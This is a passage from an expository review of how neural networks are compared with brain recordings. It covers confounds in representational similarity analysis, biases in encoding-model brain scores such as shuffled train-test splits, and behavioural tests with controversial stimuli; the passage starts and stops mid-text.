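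Resampling both factors at once overstates the uncertainty. The true variance of a score has three parts, one from the choice of people ($\sigma_P^2$), one from the choice of stimuli ($\sigma_C^2$) and one from measurement noise ($\sigma_N^2$). Resampling people alone captures $\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_N^2$, since noise also differs from person to person. Resampling stimuli alone captures $\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_N^2$. Resampling both gives $\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_C^2 + 3\sigma_N^2$, which counts the noise three times. The three results can be combined so that the surplus cancels:

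$$2\big(V_{\text{people}} + V_{\text{stimuli}}\big) - V_{\text{both}} = \sigma_P^2 + \sigma_C^2 + \sigma_N^2.$$

In the simulations, this corrected estimate was accurate with at least about 20 people and 40 stimuli. Many published comparisons use fewer people or fewer stimuli.

Even the corrected bootstrap supports generalising only to stimuli like those in the study. If objects with similar shapes also have similar textures throughout a collection of photographs, the same is true of every sample drawn from it, so resampling cannot show whether shape or texture produced the match.

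### Mimic and modulation effects

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) built pairs of systems that they knew to be different and showed that such a confound can make RSA score them as alike. In what they called the mimic effect, systems that process their inputs differently have similar geometries. In the modulation effect, the score for the same two systems depends on the stimuli used to test them.

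The first study by Dujmović and colleagues uses points on a plane. One system's geometry depends on the straight-line distance between points, through the function $e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$. The other's depends only on the angle between them as seen from the origin. The researchers tested the same two systems on two datasets, each with 50 points drawn around each of two centres. In the first dataset, the centres were at (1, 8) and (8, 1), which are 9.9 units and about 76 degrees apart. Both systems separated the clusters, and their geometries were highly correlated. In the second, the centres were at (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are the same distance apart but lie in the same direction from the origin. The second system therefore could not separate the clusters, and the correlation was low.

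The second study used real networks. The group trained VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network, on photographs from ten categories, with 5,000 training images in each, and measured how far apart the network placed the categories. They then searched for ten positions in the image, one for each category, whose distances from one another matched the distances between the categories, with a rank correlation above 0.9. They added a single pixel to every training image at the position for its category, so that the pixel's position revealed the category, and trained new networks on the altered images.

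These networks learned to classify images by the pixel alone. They were perfect when the pixel was present and close to chance without it, whereas the normal network performed equally well either way. Although the two kinds of network used different information, the RSA score between them came close to the score between two normally trained networks when the test images contained the pixels. Networks trained with pixels in unrelated positions scored much lower, as did all the pixel-trained networks when the test images had no pixels.

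The third study replaced the normal network with the inferior temporal cortex of two macaque monkeys that had seen 3,200 images in eight categories. A network that relied entirely on a white patch of five by five pixels matched the monkeys' geometry about as well as a network trained on natural photographs (no significant difference, $p = 0.38$). The patch-reliant network did better than the photograph-trained one when the comparison used single images instead of category averages, according to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, a supplement to an earlier version of the work.

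In the earlier studies, the researchers copied the target's geometry into the pixel positions. A sceptic could object that these matches prove little, because a natural confound is unlikely to mirror the target so closely. The fourth study is the most important because it answers this objection. It used a well-known set of 92 test images in six categories, for which others had recorded responses in the human inferior temporal cortex. Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels without consulting the brain data, following only the obvious hierarchy of the categories. For example, they put the pixels for living things close together, and those for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. Across five such arrangements, the pixel-reading networks again matched the human data as well as normally trained networks did ($p = 0.65$ for the difference). Pixels in random positions gave significantly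 lower scores.

Any property that follows the hierarchy of categories can produce a match in geometry. Photographs have many such properties. For example, cats and dogs resemble each other in colour, texture and outline more than either resembles a ship. The usual precautions give little protection, because held-out images contain the same confound and researchers can balance the stimuli only for properties that someone has thought of.

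Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences from RSA are "not just possible but also probable", but concede that they cannot tell whether such confounds produced any published result. The concession is safer than the conclusion, because nobody has measured how often the problem occurs with ordinary networks and photographs. The experiments prove only that two systems can have a high RSA score while processing images very differently. The group's later paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), adds circumstantial evidence. Networks with high RSA scores fail to account for the results of most psychological experiments on vision, which would be surprising if they processed images as people do.

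Even if a concept's meaning consists entirely of its relations to other concepts, so that two systems with the same geometry have the same representations by definition, the modulation effect remains a problem, because the geometries agree for some stimuli and disagree for others. A psychologist also still couldn't learn from this definition whether the visual system identifies objects by shape or by the shine of their surfaces.

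### When simple features dominate the distances

The misleading property in Dujmović and colleagues' experiments was in the stimuli, but a network's own activations can mislead in a similar way. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one particular entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even. The two properties were statistically independent, and the networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists.

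The researchers then measured how much of the activity in the last layer before the output each property accounted for. They predicted the activations from the property's value alone and computed

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat x_f\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x\rVert^2},$$

where $x$ is the activation vector measured from its average and $\hat x_f$ is the prediction. In the version of the experiment described in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy property explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, although the network used both for equally important outputs.

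This matters for RSA because the average squared distance between two random stimuli is twice the total variance, so a property accounts for the same share of both, whether that share is 50% or 5%. The dissimilarity matrix of such a network therefore mostly reflects the easy property.

Lampinen and colleagues confirmed the effect on RSA scores. A network trained on both properties looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard property did not look especially similar to each other. Networks that had learned the same several hard properties also looked less like one another than like networks that had learned only easy properties of the same inputs.

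Part of the gap comes from the order of learning, since networks learn easy properties first and these occupy more of the activity. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard property first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest of the gap arises because networks can compute some properties in more ways than others. There is essentially one simple way to copy an entry, but a network can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, and not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and these routes leave different patterns in the activations. When the researchers trained the hard property first and counted all of these patterns, the gap disappeared. They found similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks, though some combinations of architecture and task weakened or reversed them.

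Nobody knows whether brains have the same bias. If they do, two systems could match well because both respond strongly to a few simple properties of the stimuli, whatever else each computes. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why very different networks resemble the brain about equally well, which is a puzzling finding. For example, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*) compared nine architectures with the human inferior temporal cortex on 62 images, and all nine matched it well once they had been trained and then fitted to the brain data.

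The bias also affects the noise ceiling, which treats any brain activity that people do not share as noise. But if two people compute the same hard property in different ways, the difference in their brain activity is part of how each solves the problem. Lampinen and colleagues cite recent work on language comprehension which found that different people shared a few dimensions of brain activity, but that most of the activity that was reliable within each person lay outside those dimensions. A model could reach the ceiling by matching only the shared activity.

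A low RSA score counts strongly against a claim about geometry but much less against a claim about function, because Lampinen and colleagues' networks computed the same thing and still scored low against each other. This weakens the common fallback position that RSA is a poor guide for selecting models but a good one for rejecting them. An early version of *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* (Dujmović and colleagues, 2022) proposed this because any correct model of the mechanism must reproduce the brain's geometry. That is true of a model that is correct in every detail, but a network could compute the same thing as a brain without reproducing its geometry.

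### The case for RSA

Defenders of the method accept much of this. Schütt and colleagues warn that a score significantly above zero means very little, because physically similar stimuli tend to be close together in almost any system. They call it a fallacy to treat such a score as evidence for a particular model and recommend comparing several models with each other and with the noise ceiling.

Used this way, RSA needs no fitted mapping from units to voxels, so it is far less flexible than a regression with thousands of weights and has less room to produce a spurious match. It can compare a person's brain activity with a monkey's, or fMRI scans with electrode recordings. It can also identify the correct model when it is among the candidates. Schütt and colleagues generated artificial fMRI data from single layers of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and tested whether RSA could identify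 the layer. With the corrected bootstrap, a wrong layer matched the data significantly better than the right one in only 0.3% of simulations.

The success depended on knowing how the scanner distorts the signal. Each voxel averages over many neurons, and the analysis systematically picked the wrong layer when it ignored this averaging. Schütt and colleagues address this by giving the models adjustable parameters and fitting them on separate people and stimuli.

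However, fitting more freely may hide the differences between models. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tested this with human judgments instead of brain scans. The researchers fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million choices of the odd one out among pictures of objects, allowing a linear transformation of each model's features. They then simulated choices from each model and checked whether that model was the best match to its own data. This identified the correct model less than 80% of the time, even with millions of simulated choices. The errors occurred mainly because the fitting had changed the models' geometry. Without any fitting, the measurement process may mislead researchers, but a few parameters that describe the scanner are easier to justify than a free reweighting of every feature.

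Simulations like the AlexNet one also have an advantage because the true model is always among the candidates. In a comparison with a real brain, the true model is almost certainly missing, so the best-fitting model is only the best of those tested. Dujmović and colleagues still consider RSA useful for comparing well-defined hypotheses, but they object to inferring a shared mechanism when both systems are complex and the stimuli are natural images.

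### What to check in a published comparison

The number of stimuli is the quickest thing to check. If they fall into two equal groups and the comparison is with a category matrix, the reader can count the possible divisions to find the smallest p-value a permutation test could give. A smaller p-value probably came from a test that treated the distances as independent. The methods section should also state that the diagonal was left out and, if the conclusion extends to new stimuli as well as new people, that the test covered both.

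The next step is to think of a dull explanation and put a number on it. Suppose a network and a brain region have an RSA score of 0.50 for a set of words, and that both also correlate at 0.70 with a matrix of differences in word length. The partial correlation, which is what remains after removing word length, is

$$\frac{0.50 - 0.70 \times 0.70}{1 - 0.70^2} \approx 0.02.$$

Almost none of the match remains. A careful paper reports how much remains after accounting for the obvious alternative explanations, such as brightness and outline for pictures or length and frequency for words. A match that remains strong rules out only the explanations tested.

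It also helps to repeat the comparison within each category. If the score for 92 images comes mostly from the difference between living and non-living things, it will drop sharply when the analysis covers only animals. A match that holds within each category, and also with a second set of stimuli chosen on a different principle, is much harder to attribute to the category hierarchy.

Finally, the reader should compare the paper's wording with what it measured. Dujmović and colleagues ask researchers to write that the geometries are similar for the stimuli tested, rather than simply that the systems are similar. An RSA score alone is not enough to support an abstract's claim that a network "represents objects as the brain does."

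## Predicting brain recordings: brain scores and what drives them

Representational similarity analysis compares distances between a network's activation patterns without reweighting the activations. Many comparisons with brains instead use an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain recordings from the network's activations. Because the regression can give any activation a large weight, it can use information that barely affects the distances, like the hard property in Lampinen and colleagues' networks. It can also use information unrelated to what the researcher set out to study.

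### From activations to a score

Suppose people read 384 sentences in an fMRI scanner. A researcher gives a language model the same sentences and saves the activations of one layer. The model produces a vector for every token (a word or part of a word), but the recordings contain only one value per sentence for each voxel. The researcher therefore has to reduce each sentence to a single vector, either by keeping the last token's vector or by averaging or summing the vectors of all the tokens.

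Let $X$ be a table with one row of activations for each sentence, and let $y$ list one voxel's responses. Ridge regression finds the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\lVert y - Xw\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The first term measures the errors, and the second penalizes large weights. A layer of GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model often used in this research, has 1,600 activations, more than the 384 responses, so without the penalty the regression could reproduce every response exactly. With one activation, the solution would be $w = \sum xy/(\sum x^2 + \lambda)$, so if $\sum x^2$ is 100, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 100 halves the weight. Researchers try many values of $\lambda$ and keep the one that predicts best on data set aside for this purpose.

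The researcher then predicts the responses to held-out sentences and correlates the predictions $\hat y_v$ with the actual responses $y_v$ for each voxel $v$. Dividing by the noise ceiling $c$ and averaging over all $V$ voxels gives

$$\text{brain score} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\frac{r(y_v, \hat y_v)}{c}.$$

Researchers usually repeat this for every layer and report the best score. GPT2-XL has 48 layers, and picking the highest of 48 scores gives a result that is slightly too high unless the researcher chooses the layer using separate data.

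### The Brain-Score benchmark

This method comes from research on vision, where Yamins and colleagues used it in 2014 to compare networks with the ventral stream. In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score, the first large platform for evaluating many models on the same brain data. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) describes how Brain-Score originally covered the ventral stream's responses to still images and later added language regions, and how a related competition, the Algonauts challenge, extended the approach to the whole brain and moved from still images to films with sound.

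Advocates of such benchmarks expect every current model to be wrong in some respects, but hope to learn from trends across many models which properties make a model match the brain better. In vision, for example, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted the inferior temporal cortex better, which was evidence that this part of the brain serves object recognition. But the argument depends on the differences between models' scores being meaningful, and an error that affects some models more than others can create a false trend.

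### Forty-three language models

In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues applied this strategy to language. They tested 43 models on three sets of recordings, all from brain areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of nonsense words. The models ranged from static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector wherever it appears, to large transformers. GPT2-XL predicted the recordings best overall.

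| Recordings | People | Noise ceiling | GPT2-XL's brain score | Implied raw correlation | Share of all variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages read one sentence at a time (fMRI) | 10 | 0.32 | about 100% | 0.32 | 10% |
| Single sentences read word by word (ECoG) | 5 | 0.17 | about 100% | 0.17 | 3% |
| Spoken stories (fMRI) | 5 | 0.20 | 32% | 0.06 | 0.4% |

The last two columns are calculated from the others by multiplying the score by the ceiling and then squaring the result. They show that even a perfect score can mean predicting only a small part of the recorded signal. Schrimpf and colleagues treat the rest as noise, which is reasonable for short recordings of a few people. But the score then depends heavily on the estimated ceiling. If the true ceiling for the single sentences were 0.20 instead of 0.17, GPT2-XL's score would fall from 100% to 85%.

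Models that were better at predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles had higher brain scores ($r = 0.44$). Performance on other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, was not associated with higher brain scores. The models that predicted words best were also the best at predicting how long people took to read each word. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms" of the brain, meaning that the brain's language system is built to predict.

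Schrimpf and colleagues also found that training mattered less than expected. GPT2-XL with random weights still averaged about 51% of the ceiling. Because the score is a ratio of correlations, this is only about 26% of the explainable variance, but that is still high for an untrained model. They suggested that the transformer architecture itself might make computations more brain-like.

They ran two checks for errors. Random word vectors with as many dimensions as GPT2-XL's scored below 15%, so having many features was not enough. The untrained models' scores also agreed with a comparison of dissimilarity matrices, which involves no fitting. But neither check would have revealed the problem that other researchers found later. Random word vectors don't make neighbouring sentences similar, and if the model and the brain each respond similarly to neighbouring sentences, their dissimilarity matrices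 will also agree.

### Neighbouring sentences on both sides of the split

fMRI signals change slowly, and participants read one sentence every eight seconds. If a reader is a little more alert during one passage than the next, a voxel's responses to all four sentences in that passage may be slightly high regardless of their meaning. The sentences within a passage also share a topic.

Schrimpf and colleagues used shuffled splits, which assign sentences to the training and test data at random. For example, the first, second and fourth sentences of a passage might be in the training data and the third in the test data. A regression can then predict the response to the third sentence fairly well from its neighbours' responses, as long as the model gives neighbouring sentences similar vectors. Contiguous splits prevent this by keeping each passage entirely in the training data or the test data.

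Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, measured how much difference this makes. They built a set of features that contains no language and records only which sentences were close together in time. Each sentence starts as a row of zeros with a single 1 in its own position, and blurring then adds smaller values at the positions of nearby sentences in the same passage. In a simplified version, the first sentence of a four-sentence passage becomes (1, 0.6, 0.1, 0) and the second becomes (0.6, 1, 0.6, 0.1), with zeros for every other passage.

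With shuffled splits, they predicted the brain recordings better than GPT2-XL did in both experiments in the passage data. They accounted for 81.5% of the variance GPT2-XL explained in the larger experiment and 62.7% in the smaller one. With contiguous splits, they predict nothing, because a test passage's features are zero for every sentence in the training data, so the regression never learns weights for those features.

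To calculate such percentages, researchers fit one regression with the simple features, one with the language model and one with both. In an invented example, the simple features explain 3% of the variance in the recordings, GPT2-XL explains 4% and the two together explain 4.5%. GPT2-XL then adds 1.5 points, so the simple features account for $1 - 1.5/4$, or 62.5%, of its success. Part of that 62.5% may reflect language rather than an artefact, because sentences in the same passage also resemble each other in meaning. Splitting the variance in this way cannot separate language from artefact in these data.

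The choice of split changed which layers of GPT2-XL scored best, which a constant inflation of every score would not have done. The early and late layers scored highest with shuffled splits, whereas the middle layers scored highest with contiguous splits. Across layers, the correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. Schrimpf and colleagues' paper had reported that middle-to-late layers predicted the passages best. Feghhi and colleagues noted that the scores released with that paper showed the opposite pattern, and they could not explain the discrepancy.

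The same group later published a broader version of the work in *Nature Communications*, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). It tested 45 models and all three ways of reducing a passage's tokens to one vector per sentence. For the passages as a whole, the correlations between the two layer profiles were −0.60, −0.86 and −0.85, depending on the method. The single-sentence recordings were less vulnerable. Their profiles agreed moderately well, with correlations from 0.52 to 0.61, probably because electrical signals change faster than blood oxygen.

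### Sentence length, position and single words

Contiguous splits remove the leak between neighbouring sentences, but they don't remove confounds. In the passage data, brain responses depended on a sentence's length and its position in the passage (first to fourth). Feghhi and colleagues showed that length and position accounted for 98.4% of the variance that untrained GPT2-XL explained in the larger experiment and all of it in the smaller one.

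GPT2-XL's vectors carry information about sentence length even when its weights are random, because its activation function lets positive numbers through and shrinks most negative ones to nearly zero. The average output is therefore positive even when the inputs average zero, and adding up the vectors of a 20-word sentence gives about twice as much of this positive amount as adding up those of a ten-word sentence. GPT2-XL also adds a fixed vector to each token depending on its place in the text, so sentences at the same place in different passages end up with similar vectors. A regression can recover both length and position from an untrained model, and this is the architectural bias that lets transformers predict these recordings.

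The trained model did better than this, but simple features also explained most of its success. In Feghhi and colleagues' analysis, length, position and static word embeddings accounted for 81% and 90% of what GPT2-XL explained in the two passage experiments. Hadidi and colleagues similarly found that position, word rate and a standard set of word embeddings accounted for more than 85% of GPT2-XL's success on the passages, and that position and word rate alone accounted for more than 80% on the single sentences. Adding GPT2-XL to the simple features significantly improved the predictions for only about 3.4% of voxels and 4.7% of electrodes. The story data contained almost nothing that any model could predict.

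These recordings offer little evidence either way on whether the brain match depends on a language model's ability to combine words in context. Hadidi and colleagues point out that in the single-sentence data, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning. Word position predicts this rise, but the rise may still be part of language comprehension. The small datasets also put large models at a disadvantage, because a regression with 1,600 noisy inputs overfits more easily than one with five.

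Toneva's text-only models predicted activity in the auditory cortex through word length, another confound that contiguous splits can't remove. An analyst can add word length to the regression and check how much the model still contributes, as Hadidi and colleagues did with position.

Toneva also describes "brain-tuning", further training a language model on brain recordings of people listening to stories. The tuned models can predict the brain activity of new people hearing new stories, and they use more than word length to do it, which may make them better research tools. But because they were trained to predict brain activity, a high brain score doesn't show that they came to resemble the brain on their own.

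### Does the brain predict the next word?

Hadidi and colleagues repeated the test of next-word prediction on 36 of the original models. With contiguous splits, models that predicted the next word better still had higher brain scores across all the models, but the correlation was no longer significant without the two static word embeddings.

Two models that lie far from the rest can produce a correlation on their own. Suppose that brain score and next-word prediction are unrelated among 34 models, and that two others, both static embeddings, are five standard deviations below their average on both measures. The correlation for all 36 is then about 0.58, with a p-value well below 0.001. This is evidence that static embeddings do poorly on both measures, but not that better predictors are more like the brain among models that use context.

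The advantage of one-directional transformers such as GPT2-XL, which read only the preceding words, also depended on how the researchers turned token vectors into a sentence vector. When they used only the vector of the last token, which is always a full stop in the passage data, 51.1% of comparisons significantly favoured a one-directional transformer over a bidirectional one, which can also read the words that follow. When they averaged or summed the vectors, fewer than 10% did. This is probably because a one-directional model has access to the whole sentence only at the last token, so that token's vector works as a summary. A bidirectional model has access to the whole sentence at every token, so the full stop's vector need not summarise it.

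Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who works with encoding models, reviewed a draft of this work in June 2025. He calls the criticism of shuffled splits "unequivocally correct" but warns readers not to apply it to the whole field (Nastase, 2025, *Open reviews*). Many groups had avoided the error. Caucheteux and King's papers report contiguous splits, Huth's group usually tests on a separate story, and Hasson's group, which has worked with Nastase, also holds out continuous stretches. The published version of the reanalysis supports this warning, since only one of the 28 language studies it lists that used other datasets had shuffled its data. But only one of the eight studies that did use shuffled splits had clearly said so, which makes the error hard for readers to notice.

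Nastase also argues that the original recordings were unusual. They came from at most ten people, who mostly read short, artificial texts, and the selected brain areas had uniformly high activity during sentences. An encoding model predicts rises and falls in activity, so these areas may be poor places to test one. The link between next-word prediction and brain scores also appears in larger datasets. Caucheteux and King found it in fMRI recordings of 100 people and MEG recordings of 95, and another group found it in a few people who had each listened to five hours of stories.

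Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, propose that predicting the next word is a very good way to learn useful features of language. To guess how a sentence continues, a model needs information about parts of speech, the topic and what each pronoun refers to. A brain that understands speech needs the same information whether or not it predicts anything. Better word prediction would then come with a higher brain score because both come from richer features, so Antonello and Huth do not think this link shows that the brain predicts words.

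One piece of evidence for this view is that layers in the middle of the network usually predict brain recordings better than the layers whose activations are best for predicting the next word. If the shared objective explained the match, one might expect the match to be strongest near the output, where the model makes its prediction. This isn't decisive, since a brain that predicts would also need intermediate steps. There is separate evidence that people anticipate words. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, found brain signals related to a coming word hundreds of milliseconds before it began.

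The brain may well predict words, but a correlation between networks' brain scores and their next-word prediction is weak evidence that it does. The correlation is about as likely under the feature account. Goldstein and colleagues' timing evidence is more relevant because it concerns what the brain does before a word arrives.

### Why different models score alike

Very different models often have similar brain scores, which suggests that the scores don't measure how closely a model works like the brain. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) compared 224 vision models with human fMRI data in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*. Convolutional networks and transformers scored almost equally well, as did models with quite different training tasks. The variety of images in the training data affected scores more than architecture or training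 task did. Conwell and colleagues concluded that the usual methods "may be too flexible" to tell such models apart.

If a layer carries the few features that a brain area responds to, a linear regression predicts the area's recordings from those features and gives everything else in the layer weights near zero. Two networks could therefore differ in most of their activations and still get the same brain score.

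Layers whose activity is spread over many dimensions have more features to choose from. A common measure of this spread is the effective dimensionality,

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2},$$

where $v_i$ is the variance of the activations along the $i$-th independent direction. Four directions with equal variance give $D = 4$. If one direction has a variance of 1 and the other three have 0.1 each, $D$ is only about 1.6. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, found that networks with a higher $D$ tended to predict the visual cortex better, in both people and monkeys.

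A sceptic could conclude from this result that networks score well by having many features rather than the right ones. Elmoznino and Bonner instead consider high dimensionality a real strength, partly because the high-dimensional networks were also better at learning new categories of images. Both readings fit the data. Either way, a researcher who claims that a particular architecture or training task makes a network more brain-like should first compare it with networks of the same dimensionality.

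Dimensionality can't fully explain brain scores. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) found that correlations between language models and fMRI data remained after reducing the number of dimensions. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) found that the dimensions shared by vision networks with different designs, tasks and training images were also the ones that matched the brain best. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions barely changed its similarity to the brain.

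Chen and Bonner's finding suggests that so many models may score alike because they all learn the same few features of natural images, which brains also have. If so, the similarity between networks and brains is real, but it can't support a claim that one architecture is more brain-like than another, because the networks all share the features that match the brain.

This finding may be compatible with the benefit of high dimensionality because the measures differ. A similarity score based on distances mostly reflects the directions with the largest variance, whereas a regression can also use directions with less variance. A network could therefore match the brain's geometry with only a few dimensions but need many to predict the finer differences between voxels.

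Because we don't know how the brain works, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested the method on an artificial network whose architecture they did know. They treated the network's activations as brain data and checked whether encoding models and centred kernel alignment could identify what kind of network had produced them. The results varied widely and depended on factors unrelated to the architecture, such as the choice of images. If the method sometimes fails to identify the architecture of a fully known network, a small difference in brain scores can't establish the architecture of the visual cortex. The experiments on human judgments in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* led to the same conclusion, since the best-fitting model was often not the true one.

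*Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* presents a more general objection. Neuroscientists have never agreed on what makes a good model of the brain, and the paper argues that instead of settling that question, they adopted predictive accuracy as a stand-in and optimised for it. It describes a case where the most predictive models lacked key properties of the brain circuit they were supposed to explain. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that someone who already knows important facts about a circuit should test a model against those facts directly, even if the model has the highest score.

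### Do better models become more brain-like?

By contrast, *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2026), the largest recent study, found that models that performed better also matched the brain better. It compared 630 vision and language models with fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. The correlation between performance and brain match was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. During training, a model's brain match also predicted its later performance more reliably than its performance predicted its later brain match. The researchers interpret this as convergent evolution, in which artificial and biological systems independently arrive at similar solutions.

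With this many models, the trend is unlikely to depend on two outliers. But the models range from 1.33 million to 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and larger models usually have wider layers and more training data. Anything that improves with size would correlate with performance across such a range. The order of events during training also doesn't show whether a match with the brain contributes to performance. If models learn general features first and become good at their tasks later, the match will appear early either way.

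Another limit is that people were looking at photographs, so the language models' scores reflect information about what is in the photographs and don't show whether these models process sentences as people do. The study still makes it hard to believe that the match is entirely an accident of a few small datasets, and it supports the idea of shared features, which Antonello and Huth, and Chen and Bonner, would also expect.

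In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) tested whether models and brains go through similar stages in the same order. They used MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. They reversed the usual regression and predicted the model's activations from the brain. For nine layers of each model, they found the time, relative to the start of a word, when the brain signal best predicted that layer. Deeper layers matched later brain activity. Averaged over nine models, the correlation between depth and time was 0.99.

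Untrained models did not show this pattern, so the architecture alone can't explain it. The pattern also grew stronger with model size. In a family of eight models that differ only in size, the correlation rose from 0.44 (not significant) for the smallest to 0.96 for the largest. Giving a model more context also strengthened the pattern. Two models that aren't transformers, Mamba and RecurrentGemma, showed it too. Bidirectional models showed it much less clearly, even though they predicted the brain signal about as well as the others.

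The correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from only nine layers, and these are not independent. Each layer of a transformer adds a little to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations and should match the brain at similar times. If the best time drifted in one direction with depth, it would drift in the predicted direction about half the time by chance. The direction was also the same in many models and in each of the three listeners, which is stronger evidence, though models trained on similar text aren't fully independent tests either.

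Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and language models share "a similar computational path". Their data support a weaker claim, that both go from features available early to features that take longer to work out. Many systems that build complex features from simple ones would do this. To show that the path is the same, researchers would need to find specific intermediate steps that occur in both systems and that a different way of understanding speech would not need.

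### Using another brain as the standard

Some researchers propose measuring models against other people's brains instead of a noise ceiling. Feather and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, adapt Turing's test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its answers from a person's. A model passes their version if its internal activity resembles a person's brain activity as closely as another person's does. This resembles Cao and Yamins's earlier proposal to judge networks by the mappings that hold between individual animals. Thobani and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, extend this idea to the choice of regression by looking for a kind of mapping that is just flexible enough to match one animal's brain to another's.

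It is sensible to test whether a model predicts a person's brain recording as well as another person's recording does, but noise can easily make this standard too low. Suppose that two people's brains carry exactly the same signal and that half the variance in each recording is noise. The two recordings then correlate at only 0.5. A model has no measurement noise, so one that captured the signal perfectly would correlate with either recording at $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. A model that captured only half of the signal's variance would still correlate at $0.71 \times 0.71 = 0.5$, the same as the other person's recording. To avoid this, researchers can average many people's recordings before using them as a predictor, or correct for the noise.

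Höfling and colleagues ran the comparison on 47 vision models, using fMRI recordings of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. With regression, the best models matched the brains at least as well as the brains matched each other in almost every visual area. In most areas, several models with different architectures, training data and tasks were effectively tied for first place. With representational similarity analysis, there was no similar sign that the models had reached the level of the match between brains. Whether a model passes the test can therefore depend on which measure the researcher chooses.

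To distinguish between the tied models, Höfling and colleagues compared each one with the whole brain. A person's primary visual cortex is most similar to the same area in another person's brain, less similar to a neighbouring area and least similar to distant areas. If a layer of a network really resembles the primary visual cortex, it should show the same pattern of stronger and weaker matches. The invented example below shows how similar one person's primary visual cortex and two models are to four areas in another person's brain.

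| Compared with | Another person's primary visual cortex | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary visual cortex | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Secondary visual cortex | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Motion area | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Face area | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The two models tie at 0.60 on a benchmark for the primary visual cortex, but model A's pattern correlates with the person's at more than 0.99 and model B's at only 0.04. Model B matches the motion and face areas almost as well as the primary visual cortex, so its high score on the benchmark is weak evidence that it resembles that area in particular.

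In the real data, these patterns were very stable across people, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them. Models that had tied on the ordinary comparison also differed sharply on this test. This is a serious problem for claims that a certain layer corresponds to a certain brain area, since such claims rule out a roughly equal match everywhere. The test may be a little unfair to the models, because two people watching the same video may also share eye movements and moments of surprise. These could affect many brain areas at once, and no vision model has them.

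Höfling and colleagues suggest judging models according to their purpose. A model used only to predict how a brain area will respond to new images needs only a high score on such images. That score is not enough to claim that the model computes what the brain area computes. To support that claim, the model should at least match that area better than it matches other areas, as another person's brain does.

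## Using behaviour and stimuli that separate rival explanations

A photographed cat has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a network that recognises it could be relying on either. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter can make a picture that combines conflicting features, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. A network should label this picture a cat if it relies on outline and an elephant if it relies on texture. Geirhos and colleagues ran this test in 2019, as Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) recount in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. People go by the outline, but a standard network labelled the picture an elephant with 64% confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers.

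Testing on more photographs would do little to separate two accurate models. If each labels 98 of 100 photographs correctly, they can disagree on at most four. The more accurate model may also be less humanlike. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, imagine a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. Such a network could be very accurate without using anything that a person looks at.

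### Benchmarks and controlled experiments

Bowers and colleagues argue that research on vision networks has relied on the wrong kind of test. A benchmark such as Brain-Score gives each model a score averaged over pictures that differ in many ways at once, whereas a controlled experiment changes one property and measures the effect. Some of Brain-Score's data come from controlled experiments, including one that compared photographs with line drawings, but the benchmark averages over the conditions, which hides any difference between them.

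When researchers did run controlled experiments, networks often behaved quite unlike people.

| What the experimenter changed | People | Networks |
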